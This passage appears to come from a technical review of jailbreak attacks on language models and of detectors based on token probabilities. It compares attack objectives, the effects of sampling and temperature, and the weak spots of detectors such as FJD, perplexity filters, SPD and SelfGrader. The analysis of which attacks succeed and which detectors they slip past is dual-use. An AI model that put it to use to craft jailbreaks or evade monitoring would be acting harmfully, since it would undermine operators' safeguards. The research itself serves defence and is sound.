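| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.09, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.52 | 0.12, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B, recovery training | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.37 |

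Extra samples can't lower the ASR, but the size of the increase indicates how much a prompt's success depends on chance. GCG's ASR on Gemma rose from 0.25 with one sample per prompt to 0.73 with 50. It would have stayed at 0.25 if each prompt either always succeeded or always failed, and would have risen to almost 1 if every prompt had the same 25% chance per sample. So some prompts hardly ever worked, while many others succeeded on some samples and failed on others, even though GCG had optimised them all for the same kind of opening.

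Harm scores tended to form two or three clusters, corresponding to refusals, compliant but irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. The refusal cluster shrank as GCG progressed, but for most models the share of non-refusals that were harmful was about the same late in the run as early on. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to the affirmative objective, which favours compliance but provides no signal about harm once the model complies.

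This pattern favours the attacker more than the one in *AdvPrefix*. If the share of non-refusals that are harmful stays constant, fewer refusals mean more harmful answers. In the hand-labelled attacks, that share seems to have fallen as the loss improved, which cancelled most of the benefit. The studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Optimisation did not make the non-refusals themselves more harmful in either study.

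Beyer and colleagues also compared the ASR@50 of each intermediate prompt with that of the first prompt in the same run. Only GCG consistently found better prompts as it ran. The other three attacks may succeed largely because of repeated attempts or a good starting point. For example, AutoDAN's hand-written templates already worked very well on Gemma and Llama 3.1 before any optimisation. High success rates for these attacks are therefore poor evidence that they succeeded by gradually concentrating probability on a target.

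### Spreading the first token instead

The entropy loss is a more direct test of whether concentration is necessary, because it favours a diffuse first-token distribution and has no target text. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with this loss and, for comparison, with the usual affirmative target.

| Model | ASR@1, affirmative | ASR@1, entropy | ASR@50, affirmative | ASR@50, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
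| Gemma 3 1B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, recovery training | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With one sample, the affirmative target did better on every model. With 50 samples, spreading the first token's probability did slightly better on Llama 3.1 and the recovery-trained Llama 2, but worse on Gemma and the model with circuit breakers. Beyer and colleagues describe the two objectives as comparable on every model except the one with circuit breakers, but the gap was larger on Gemma (8 points) than on that model (4 points).

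The gaps at 50 samples are too small to show that either objective has a clear advantage. With 100 requests, the difference between the objectives on Gemma or Llama 3.1 would have a standard error of about 5 points if their results were independent. The affirmative GCG attack also had an ASR@50 of 0.73 on Gemma and 0.65 on Llama 3.1 in the earlier comparison of four attacks, but 0.87 and 0.79 here. That 14-point difference on each model is larger than the difference between the objectives.

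Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that an attack must concentrate probability on an affirmative target. The entropy loss does not reward such a target, yet optimising it produced harmful answers to most requests on three of the four models. Success rates don't measure how diffuse the first-token distributions became, since a search can stop well short of its optimum. Probability may also become concentrated again later in the response, as the model conditions on its own text.

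Beyer and colleagues were surprised that the entropy loss succeeded on the recovery-trained Llama 2. They conjecture that the model's training covered a particular class of affirmative answers, while the entropy loss elicits a wider range. *AdvPrefix* offers a similar explanation for why newer models resist the standard target but not the selected prefixes. Neither study tests its explanation against the models' training data. The conjecture can't explain why the affirmative objective did almost as well on this Llama 2 model, with an ASR@50 of 0.52 compared with 0.55 for the entropy loss.

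### Reliability and repeated attempts

One way to read the table is that concentration makes each attempt more reliable, while spread makes at least one success more likely over many attempts. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 37 of 100 requests and never on the rest. Its ASR is 0.37 whether it gets one sample per request or 50. If another attack has an independent 5% chance of success with each response to every request, its ASR rises from 0.05 with one sample to 0.92 with 50.

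The reported rates are consistent with a mild form of this trade-off. Dividing ASR@1 by ASR@50 gives a rough estimate of the average chance that a response succeeds, counting only requests where at least one response succeeded. For Llama 3.1, this is 0.47 with the affirmative target and 0.35 with the entropy loss. For Gemma, it is 0.23 and 0.08. On both models, the affirmative attack was more reliable on requests where it succeeded at least once.

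This reliability is only relative, however, because affirmative prompts also gained a great deal from repeated sampling. Their ASR rose from 0.20 to 0.87 on Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.79 on Llama 3.1. Gains this large are possible even when the opening is highly concentrated. If a is 0.99 and h₁ is 0.3, about 30% of responses will be harmful even though nearly all begin the same way, and 50 samples will almost certainly include a harmful one. The benefit of repeated sampling can therefore come from variation after the opening, but these success rates don't show how much comes from there and how much from variation in the first token.

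After five steps of the attack, the affirmative-target and entropy objectives had the same ASR@1 on Gemma (0.11) and nearly the same on Llama 3.1 (0.22 and 0.23). With 50 samples, the entropy objective was already ahead, by 0.56 to 0.44 on Gemma and 0.64 to 0.46 on Llama 3.1. This fits the gradients derived earlier, since both losses first take probability from the refusal and only later push the distribution in different directions. By step 250, the affirmative target had the higher ASR@1 on both models and had caught up or nearly caught up at 50 samples.

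The smallest single-sample rates are too noisy for the same analysis. On the recovery-trained Llama 2, the entropy loss has an ASR@1 of 0.01 and an ASR@50 of 0.55. With independent sampling, an average success rate of 0.01 per response could give an ASR@50 of at most about 0.39, however the rate varied between requests, so the true average was probably higher. Of the four single-sample gaps, only the one on Gemma is clearly larger than chance would explain with 100 requests, although all four are in the same direction.

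Another comparison suggests that reliability depends less on decoding than one might expect. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found an average success rate of 16.43% for greedy responses and 14.07% for single sampled ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063). Greedy decoding should have a substantial advantage if harmful answers depended on the affirmative opening and that opening were usually the most likely one, but only by a small margin. The small gap is a reason to doubt that this was typical, although an average over attacks and models could hide it in some of them.

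### Stopping short of certainty

An attack can also aim for a target without pushing its probability close to 1. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a loss that stops rewarding increases in a target token's probability once it exceeds 60%. They optimised suffixes on Gemma-3-12B, appended each one to 100 other requests, and measured the average harmfulness of the model's answers. This tests how well a suffix carries over to new requests, rather than whether it succeeds on the request used in the search.

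For suffixes optimised on one request, the capped loss had a lower median score than the ordinary target-likelihood loss. The ranking reversed for suffixes optimised on ten requests at once, where the capped loss's median was about 1.5 times the ordinary loss's single-request median or higher, depending on how one reads the baseline. The cap may help only when there are several requests, because it stops the search from further optimising those where the target is already likely and lets it work on those where refusal still dominates.

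The result shows that an attack can succeed when the loss doesn't reward pushing target tokens close to certainty. Rewarding near-certainty may even make it harder to find one suffix that works on many requests. Target tokens can still pass 60% probability under this loss, so the result doesn't show that a diffuse distribution is enough.

Other changes to the loss made little difference. In the single-request setting, a margin loss that gave extra weight to the first token scored slightly below the ordinary loss. Changing the target's content helped more. Ben-Tov and Sharif raised the median score by a factor of more than 1.5 by using the opening of an answer from a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. Matching the copy's whole output distribution, which need not be concentrated on one phrase, gave a similar gain. As in *AdvPrefix*, the choice of target text seems to matter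 more than how much certainty the loss requires.

### Temperature

Sampling temperature changes concentration without changing the prompt, so it offers another way to separate their effects. If the first token were a choice between a target and one rival, dividing the logits by a temperature T would raise the target's odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, a target probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.91, and one of 0.6 would fall to 0.55. Refusals would also become less likely, since a target with a probability of 0.01 against a single refusal word would rise to 0.09.

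A whole response depends on many such choices, and Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that temperature has a weaker effect on it. The paper models attacks that make random changes to a harmful request and sample responses to each version. The chance that a response is harmful is

p(T) = exp(−α − η/T)

where α is a barrier that depends on the request, and η is a barrier that also depends on the random change. Both are at least partly the result of alignment, but temperature acts only on η. It follows that

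p(T) = exp(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

If temperature acted on the whole barrier, a request with a 5% chance of harm at T = 1 would have a 22% chance at T = 2 and a 0.25% chance at T = 0.5. With α held fixed at 1.81, the average that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the predictions are 9% and 1.5%, and the chance can't exceed exp(−α), or about 16%, at any temperature. In a test on 100 requests at four new temperatures, holding α fixed reduced the prediction error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5 compared with letting temperature act on the whole barrier.

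On this account, flattening the distribution helps an attacker only up to a point, and it can't make up for a prompt that leaves the chance of harm close to zero. Repeated sampling also helps only up to a point. At first, another response to the same version of a request is worth as much as a new version, but returns diminish once the number of responses approaches exp(α). Using each model's average α, that is about 2 responses for Llama-3.1-8B, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B and 15 for Gemma-2-9B.

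The fitted values depend heavily on the judge. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's responses, only 14% of those the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. The 9% and 16% in the example are therefore rates of flagged responses, and the rates of harmful responses would be much lower. Biroli's model also assumes that each change to the prompt is random and independent of the last, so it excludes iterative attacks such as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. An optimised suffix might lower α itself, and the ceiling that temperature can't lift for random variations would then no longer apply.

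## First-token confidence as a sign of attack

A model computes its first-token distribution before it writes anything, so a detector that reads first-token confidence adds very little computation. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD). It flags a prompt as an attack if first-token confidence is below a threshold, on the premise that confidence is lower for jailbreaks than for ordinary prompts. On one set of benign prompts, Llama 2 took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 without it.

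The premise seems to conflict with the target-likelihood objective, which rewards an attack for making the first token nearly certain. The results suggest that each view holds for only some models.

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna and Guanaco. Vicuna and Guanaco are Llama models fine-tuned on conversations, without the extensive safety training that Llama-2-Chat received. The attacks used harmful requests from AdvBench, which contains 520. For comparison, they drew an equal number of benign prompts from Pure-Dove (conversations between people and GPT-4), Open-Platypus (reasoning problems) and SuperGLUE (language-understanding tasks).

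### The added instruction and the temperature

FJD puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the prompt before measuring the model's confidence in its first response token. Chen and colleagues call this an affirmative instruction because it affirms what the model can already do. The term is unrelated to the affirmative openings that attacks aim for. They expect the instruction to raise confidence more on benign prompts than on attacks, because an attack draws the model's attention away from the instruction. When they estimated how strongly each part of the input influenced Vicuna-7B's first response token, the instruction contributed more on benign prompts than on attacks. The difference was smaller over the first five or ten tokens.

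FJD also divides the logits by a temperature. The AUC depends only on how the detector ranks prompts, so a temperature that lowered every prompt's confidence but kept the same order would not change the AUC. Chen and colleagues use two small distributions to show how temperature can change the order.

| Logits | Top probability, temperature 1 | Top probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
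| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Log-odds explain the reversal. If the top token leads n equally likely rivals by g nats, its log-odds at temperature T are

g/T − ln n

Raising the temperature shrinks the top token's lead but not the penalty for having more rivals. The distribution with logits 10, 9 and 1 has a lead of 1 nat over what is effectively a single rival, while the other has a lead of 2 nats over two rivals. The top token's log-odds in the two distributions are 1.0 and 1.3 at temperature 1, but about 0.5 and 0.3 at temperature 2. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.45. Temperatures above 1 therefore lower the rank of prompts whose remaining probability is spread over many tokens, and temperatures below 1 raise it.

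Chen and colleagues argue that a temperature above 1 helps because attacks spread the remaining probability more evenly than benign prompts do. But this can't explain any benefit on models where they used a temperature below 1. They chose each model's temperature by how well it performed on training data, and for FJD it was below 1 on two of the six models (0.35 on Vicuna-13B and 0.79 on Guanaco-13B). Without the added instruction, it was below 1 on four.

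They also give a real example from Llama2-7B. At temperature 1, an AutoDAN prompt had slightly higher confidence than a benign one (0.9999807 against 0.9999777), but at 1.25 it had slightly lower confidence (0.9998046 against 0.9998197). These differences are tiny, and rounding may have affected them. The benign prompt's reported confidence at 1.25 is just above the maximum that an exact softmax could give, about 0.99981, based on its confidence at temperature 1.

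### Reversed results

The table gives the AUC of first-token confidence without the added instruction. A value above 0.5 means attacks usually produce lower confidence than benign prompts, which is the pattern FJD relies on. Chen and colleagues divide the hand-written attacks into those that set the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training ("competing goals") and those that put the request in a form that safety training may not have covered ("unusual format"). The cipher attack encodes the request.

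| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | Hand-written, competing goals | Hand-written, unusual format | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.923 | 0.964 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.756 | 0.984 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.964 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.489 | 0.491 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.632 | 0.771 | 0.627 | 0.527 | 0.472 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.030 | 0.171 | 0.431 | 0.563 | 0.797 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.520 | 0.047 | 0.551 | 0.660 | 0.303 |

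Low confidence is a fairly good sign of every attack on the Llama 2 models, but not of every attack on the other models. For GCG on Vicuna-7B, the AUC of 0.030 means that confidence was higher on a random attack prompt than on a random benign prompt 97% of the time. An alarm for high confidence, rather than low, would have had an AUC of 0.970. For GCG on Vicuna-13B, where the AUC was 0.520, neither alarm would work. Attacks and benign prompts might have had similar confidence, or some attacks might have had far higher confidence than benign prompts and others far lower.

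These scores use a tuned temperature, but tuning did not cause the reversal. At temperature 1, AutoDAN's AUC was 0.162 on Vicuna-7B and 0.874 on Llama2-7B, close to the values in the table.

The direction also depends on the attack. On Vicuna-7B, the AUC was 0.291 for MAC, a variant of GCG, but 0.847 for AdvPrompter, which uses a second language model to write readable prompts. Reversing the alarm on this model would therefore catch most GCG prompts but miss most AdvPrompter prompts. An alarm for unusually high or low confidence might catch both, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. PAIR, which has no target prefix, had an AUC close to chance on both Vicuna models (0.553 and 0.529) and above 0.91 on both Llama 2 models.

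Hand-written attacks can also make a model more confident in its first token than benign prompts do. Three of the 28 hand-written attacks use prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its response. Their AUCs ranged from 0.027 to 0.341 on Vicuna-7B, so they reversed the score there, as optimised attacks did. The AUCs ranged from 0.674 to 0.981 on Guanaco-7B and from 0.896 to 0.971 on Llama2-7B.

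### What the full method corrects

With both additions, FJD has an AUC above 0.7 in every case.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | Hand-written, competing goals | Hand-written, unusual format | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.973 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.952 | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.822 |
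| Vicuna-7B | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.863 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.783 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.888 |

The instruction accounts for most of the gain. For AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B, it raised the AUC from 0.162 to 0.786, and the temperature then added only 0.010. For the AUC to rise that much with the instruction, at least 62% of the pairs of attack and benign prompts must have changed order.

FJD can still do worse than a simpler score. On Vicuna-7B, reversing the plain score would have separated GCG from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.970, against 0.725 for FJD. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues report, FJD caught 62% of the GCG prompts on this model and flagged 28% of the benign ones, compared with 99% and 2% on Llama2-7B. Prompt perplexity had an AUC of at least 0.96 against GCG on all six models, and it did better than FJD on every model except the two Llama 2 versions.

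It is also unclear how much the wording of the instruction matters. On Llama2-7B, "Let's think step by step." raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 0.887 to 0.961, about as much as a reminder to promote safety did (0.962). But low confidence was already a good sign of attack on this model, so the test doesn't show which wordings would correct a reversed score on Vicuna.

Another version replaces the written instruction with learned vectors. Chen and colleagues trained these vectors to make the first token nearly certain on benign prompts and to spread probability evenly across possible first tokens on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.989 for GCG and from 0.863 to 0.931 for the cipher attack, which was not in the training data. This may make a better detector, but it provides little evidence about how attacks by themselves affect confidence, because the training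 creates the difference that the detector measures.

Chen and colleagues also tried averaging the confidence over up to ten tokens. This improved detection in some cases but made it much worse for AutoDAN on all three 7-billion-parameter models.

### Explanations for low confidence

Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks lower confidence partly by capturing the model's attention, which they say destabilises its reasoning. They cite Arditi and colleagues, who analysed only one suffix on one small model. The later experiments on Gemma-2-2B are better evidence that GCG suffixes dominate attention. But captured attention needn't lower confidence. If a suffix supplies most of the information that reaches the last position before the response, it could concentrate probability on one token as easily as spread it across many. Captured attention better explains why the added instruction has less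 influence on attack prompts.

They also suggest that safety training leaves some resistance even when an attack gets the model to comply. Refusals still hold part of the probability, which lowers first-token confidence. This describes the middle of the optimisation path, where probability is spread out, and fits the results on Llama-2-Chat, the model with the most safety training.

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence from newer models. It compared safe and harmful responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.65 and 1.02 on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful responses also had higher entropy on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The gaps were between 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, so the distributions overlap considerably. If they were normal with equal spread, entropy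 would distinguish safe from harmful responses with an AUC of about 0.66 to 0.76.

Shen and colleagues attribute the higher entropy of harmful answers to a conflict between well-practised refusals and unfamiliar harmful output. However, they averaged entropy over the whole response, so the difference could also arise because refusals use formulaic wording and harmful answers are more open-ended. Open-ended harmless answers might have just as much entropy without any such conflict, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The average also doesn't show the entropy at the first token.

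Residual refusal might explain part of the difference between models, since Vicuna has less safety training for an attack to overcome. But Guanaco also had little safety training, and GCG prompts left Guanaco-7B less confident than benign prompts did in 96% of pairs.

The remaining suggestion is that attack prompts are unlike the text models were trained on, which makes the next token harder to predict. Yang and colleagues' finding that random tokens raise the branching factor supports this. GCG suffixes should show the effect clearly because they are mostly gibberish, yet on Vicuna-7B they produced higher confidence than nearly all benign prompts. Unfamiliar text may still have lowered confidence there, but if so, another effect raised it by more.

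All of these explanations predict lower confidence, so none can account for the reversed results by itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDAN can produce higher confidence than benign prompts and list differences between models as a limitation, but they don't explain why the direction changes.

### How far the search went

Whether an attack has higher or lower first-token confidence than a benign prompt may depend on how far the search continued after the target overtook the refusal. This is an inference from the derivation, and Chen and colleagues did not measure it. A search that goes well past that point can make the target more likely than the typical opening of a benign answer. In the earlier worked example, the attack's confidence rises from 0.69 after seven steps to 0.86 after eight, so it would overtake a benign prompt with a confidence of 0.8 at the eighth step.

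Chen and colleagues ran GCG with the same default settings on every model. A search would probably get further on a model that resists less, which would fit the contrast between Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B. This explanation fits Guanaco-7B less well, for the same reason that the residual refusal explanation does, and it can't explain the results for hand-written prefix injections. The AutoDAN results are also hard to interpret, because AutoDAN starts from a hand-written template, and the example printed in the paper tells the model how to begin its response. Vicuna's high confidence under AutoDAN may come from that instruction rather than from the search.

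The benign prompts could affect the comparison as much as the attacks do. In the Llama-2-7B example, first-token confidence on the benign prompt was 0.99998, so confidence on an attack prompt could hardly be higher. The top token might be the space with which Llama-2-7B tends to begin its responses. A suffix optimised to make the response start with a word would have to displace that space, which could lower first-token confidence whether or not the model was about to refuse. Chen and colleagues report the top probability but not which token has it, so their results can't show whether this happened.

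A direct test would be to save the prompts from each stage of a search and record the probabilities of the target's first token, the refusal tokens and the most likely token. The AUC for separating each stage's prompts from a fixed set of benign prompts should rise as the target's probability approaches the refusal's, then fall as the target becomes more likely than the refusal. Models should also differ much less when compared at the same target log-odds. If, at equal log-odds, GCG prompts still had higher confidence than benign prompts on Vicuna-7B but lower confidence on Llama2-7B, then how far the search had progressed could not be the main explanation for the difference.

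Testing prompts on a model other than the one they were optimised on would also help, because the search did not use the second model's probabilities. Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama3-8B and ChatGPT-3.5 and got AUCs between 0.877 and 0.955. But they report results only for the full method, whose added instruction can itself change the direction.

### The missing comparison

The benign sets contain no harmful requests made without an attack. An aligned model usually refuses such requests, and first-token probability is concentrated in refusals too. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue agents, averaged first-token probabilities over many requests. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95, so average first-token confidence must have been at least that high. On harmless requests, the highest average was 0.26, for "Here".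 As with Fu and colleagues' similarity scores, the low figure for harmless requests may only mean that the first word varied between requests.

Refusals also vary little after the first token. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests began with "I'm sorry, but I". Only 43% of responses sampled for refused requests at a temperature of 2 departed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens.

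FJD would therefore probably classify a plain harmful request as benign. This need not be a problem for the operator, since the model refuses the request anyway. But an alarm for high confidence would be much less useful on Vicuna-7B than the reversed AUC of 0.970 suggests. If Vicuna-7B's refusals are as concentrated as those of other aligned models, the alarm would also go off for many harmful requests that the model would refuse.

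The missing comparison also makes it hard to say what raises or lowers confidence. Besides containing an attack, the attack prompts differ from the benign ones in topic, length and the kind of answer they call for. Pure-Dove conversations, for example, average over 800 tokens, while AdvBench requests are single sentences. Running the same harmful requests with and without the attack would isolate its effect. Adding optimised suffixes to harmless requests would show whether the suffix changes confidence even when there is nothing to refuse.

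To distinguish a confident refusal from a confident attack, we need to know which token has the high probability. When selecting instructions for their experiments, Arditi and colleagues added up the first-token probabilities of typical refusal tokens and took the log-odds of the total. If "I" counts as a refusal token, a prompt scores at least 3.9 when "I" has a probability of 0.98, and −3.9 or lower when "Sure" has that probability, although first-token confidence is the same in both cases. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the same total to detect toxic prompts, and notes that it can differ greatly between toxic and benign prompts even when refusal tokens have a low probability.

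## Other detectors that read token probabilities, and attackers who know of them

First-token confidence reduces a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens to one number, which on some models is higher for attacks than for benign prompts. Other detectors keep more of the distribution or use probabilities from somewhere other than the start of the response. They should be compared with the oldest and simplest method, which scores only the prompt, by its perplexity.

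### Input perplexity

Chen and colleagues compared FJD with a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the models they tested.

| Attack | AUC of prompt perplexity | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.963 to 0.986 | 6 |
| MAC | 0.982 to 0.990 | 6 |
| AutoDAN | 0.702 to 0.817 | 6 |
| Hand-written, unusual format | 0.677 to 0.685 | 6 |
| Hand-written, competing goals | 0.491 to 0.533 | 6 |
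| AdvPrompter | 0.337 to 0.689 | 4 |
| PAIR | 0.114 to 0.325 | 4 |
| Cipher | 0.007 to 0.027 | 6 |

Perplexity detects unreadable suffixes very well but does no better than chance on hand-written prompts with competing goals, which read like ordinary text. PAIR and cipher prompts tend to have lower perplexity than ordinary questions, so the detector ranks them as less suspicious. Cipher prompts are easy to predict because they follow a fixed format with worked examples.

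An AUC near 0.97 also doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch most GCG prompts, because the share it catches depends on the threshold the operator chooses. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among plain harmful requests. The filter caught 98.6% of GCG prompts on Llama-2-7B but 75.3% on Vicuna-13B, and no AutoDAN prompts on either. On Llama-3-8B, *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a perplexity filter stopped only 38% of GCG prompts and none from five other attacks.

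The filter in Candogan and colleagues' tests caught every PAIR prompt on Vicuna-13B, but Chen and colleagues found that PAIR prompts on the same model usually had lower perplexity than benign ones. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and the 100% detection rate is hard to believe because PAIR writes readable prompts.

### Classifying the first few response tokens

Candogan and colleagues' Single-Pass Detection (SPD) takes the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the response. It feeds these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, here benign prompts and attacks that had already succeeded. The model processes the prompt only once, but the distribution at the fifth position depends on the first four response tokens, so SPD classifies the prompt just after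 the response has started.

The starting observation was that benign prompts usually leave one or two likely first tokens, while attacks leave more and so have higher entropy. This is the same direction that FJD relies on. Candogan and colleagues also expect the negative log-probabilities of the leading tokens to be smaller under attack, and they motivate this with the gradient of the target-likelihood loss. The gradient supports the expectation only for part of the search. Suppose a target with probability p competes with one refusal word that has nearly all the rest. A small gradient step on the logits then changes the negative log-probability of any third, very unlikely token in proportion to

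(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is negative while p is below 0.5 and positive above it. Unrelated tokens therefore gain probability until the target overtakes the refusal, and lose it after that. A search that continued well past that point should produce the opposite signature. Candogan and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not as a proof. The classifier doesn't depend on the argument, because it can learn either direction from examples.

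The table gives the share of attacks detected and the share of benign prompts flagged. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. AlpacaEval contains general instructions, and QNLI contains factual questions.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.75% | 100% | – | – | 0.25% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | – | 85% | – | 2.25% | 1.9% |
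| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 95.75% | 79.3% | 84% | 12.5% | 11.65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | – | – | 13% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | – | – | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.25% | – | 71% | – | 16.5% | 10.8% |

The GPT models' interfaces returned only the five most likely tokens, so for these models the classifier used five tokens at each of 25 positions. The GPT-4 detection rates come from only 40 attack prompts, and the PAP figure from only 25.

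Chen and colleagues found first-token confidence close to useless for detecting GCG prompts on Vicuna-13B. SPD detected nearly all GCG prompts on that model, though it also flagged about 12% of benign ones. The two studies used different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that the rest of the distribution, or the next few positions, contains information missing from the top probability.

The classifier learns patterns specific to the kind of attack it is trained on. Candogan and colleagues trained a separate version for Vicuna on each attack and tested it on the others.

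| Trained on | GCG detected | AutoDAN detected | PAIR detected | PAP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 5.3% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 34% | 13.25% | 82.7% | 84% |

A classifier trained on GCG recognised no AutoDAN prompts, so jailbreaks do not all change the next-token distribution in the same way. It did detect 71% of prompts from the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which, like GCG, searches for a suffix that makes a chosen opening likely. The version trained on PAIR also worked on PAP, another attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data must include the right family of attack, though not the exact method. As they note, retraining takes seconds, but someone first has to notice the new family and collect successful examples of it.

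The classifiers can also wrongly flag unfamiliar benign prompts. The Vicuna classifier flagged 67.6% of a set of coding tasks absent from the training data. Adding 200 coding examples to the training set reduced this to 8.6%. Without any such examples, the Llama 2 classifier flagged only 0.2% of the same tasks.

Candogan and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether concentration gives an attack away. They added an instruction to benign prompts telling Vicuna to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and 96.5% of the responses began that way. The false alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The classifier had therefore not learned to associate a confident affirmative opening with attacks on this model, and if anything, such an opening made a prompt look more benign.

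Some of Vicuna's false alarms also seem to come from using token probabilities as the signal. When Candogan and colleagues gave the classifier the model's final hidden states instead, false alarms fell to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and zero on QNLI. Detection improved for PAIR but dropped from 84% to 64% for the small PAP set. Most commercial interfaces don't provide hidden states, so this change is mainly available to whoever runs the model.

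### Asking the model to grade the prompt

SelfGrader instead uses token probabilities to grade the user's prompt. It places the prompt inside a grading task and asks a model how malicious it is on a scale from 0 to 100. By default, the grader is the same model that would answer the prompt. Zhang and colleagues take the logits of the 101 number tokens at the first position of the grader's reply, apply a softmax to those tokens alone, and use the probability-weighted average as the grade. If the probability is split between 40 and 90, for example, the average reflects both, whereas a written grade would give only one number.

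A second version of the task asks how benign the prompt is. If the average grades are s₊ for maliciousness and s₋ for benignness, the final score is

s = ½ s₊ + ½ (100 − s₋)

and the detector blocks anything above 50. A prompt with a maliciousness grade of 80 and a benignness grade of 30 scores 75. Before averaging, the method also discards all but the 20 or so most probable grades, so that a long tail of unlikely numbers can't move the result.

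On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.51% of attack prompts and blocked 1.91% of benign prompts. The attacks included GCG (2% passed), AutoDAN (none), a collection of hand-written jailbreaks (1.3%) and a multi-turn attack (none). SelfGrader did worst on harmful requests translated into other languages, letting through 11.75%. The benign prompts included mathematics and programming problems, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly to check that numbers in a prompt don't interfere with the grading.

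These figures include every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked. Without a defence, only about 10% of them got a harmful answer from this model, so SelfGrader probably blocks many prompts that the model would have refused anyway. That is reasonable for a filter, but it means SelfGrader's detection rate isn't comparable with SPD's, which was measured only on successful attacks.

Most of the performance depends on the instructions to the grader. The prompt contains graded examples that show what each part of the scale means, and without them 70.3% of attacks passed. Without the benignness question, fewer attacks passed (1.16%) but false alarms rose to 29.3%. Without the maliciousness question, 48.5% of attacks passed. A theorem in the paper bounds the distance between the score and an ideal grade, but the bound includes the model's error in approximating that grade, so it is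 weak when the model grades poorly.

SelfGrader provides little evidence about how attacks change the first token of a response, because it uses a distribution over grades. An attack that made "Sure" nearly certain could get the same score as one that left the probability spread over many first tokens. The method also takes longer than reading probabilities the model has already computed. It took 0.77 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.86 seconds for the undefended model to answer.

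### Entropy inside the model

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, examine the predictions a model makes while it is still processing the prompt. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the internal state at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional next-token distribution at every position in the prompt. The entropies of these distributions form a sequence, and the score describes how that sequence changes from the beginning of the prompt to the end.

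One score, monotonicity, is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Another, Kendall's τ, compares entropy at every pair of positions and ranges from −1 (entropy always falls) to 1 (entropy always rises). Neither requires a trained classifier, but the direction has to come from data, because entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and to rise on Gemma-7B.

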